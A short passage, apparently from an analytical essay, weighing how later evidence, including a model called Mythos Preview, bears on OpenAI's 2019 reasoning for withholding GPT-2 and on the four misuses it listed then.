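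Later evidence supports OpenAI's forecast about language models much better than it supports treating GPT-2 itself as dangerous. Mythos Preview adds support for OpenAI's argument that laboratories would one day need rules for withholding models, but it is no evidence of the four misuses OpenAI listed in 2019, because hacking wasn't one of them.
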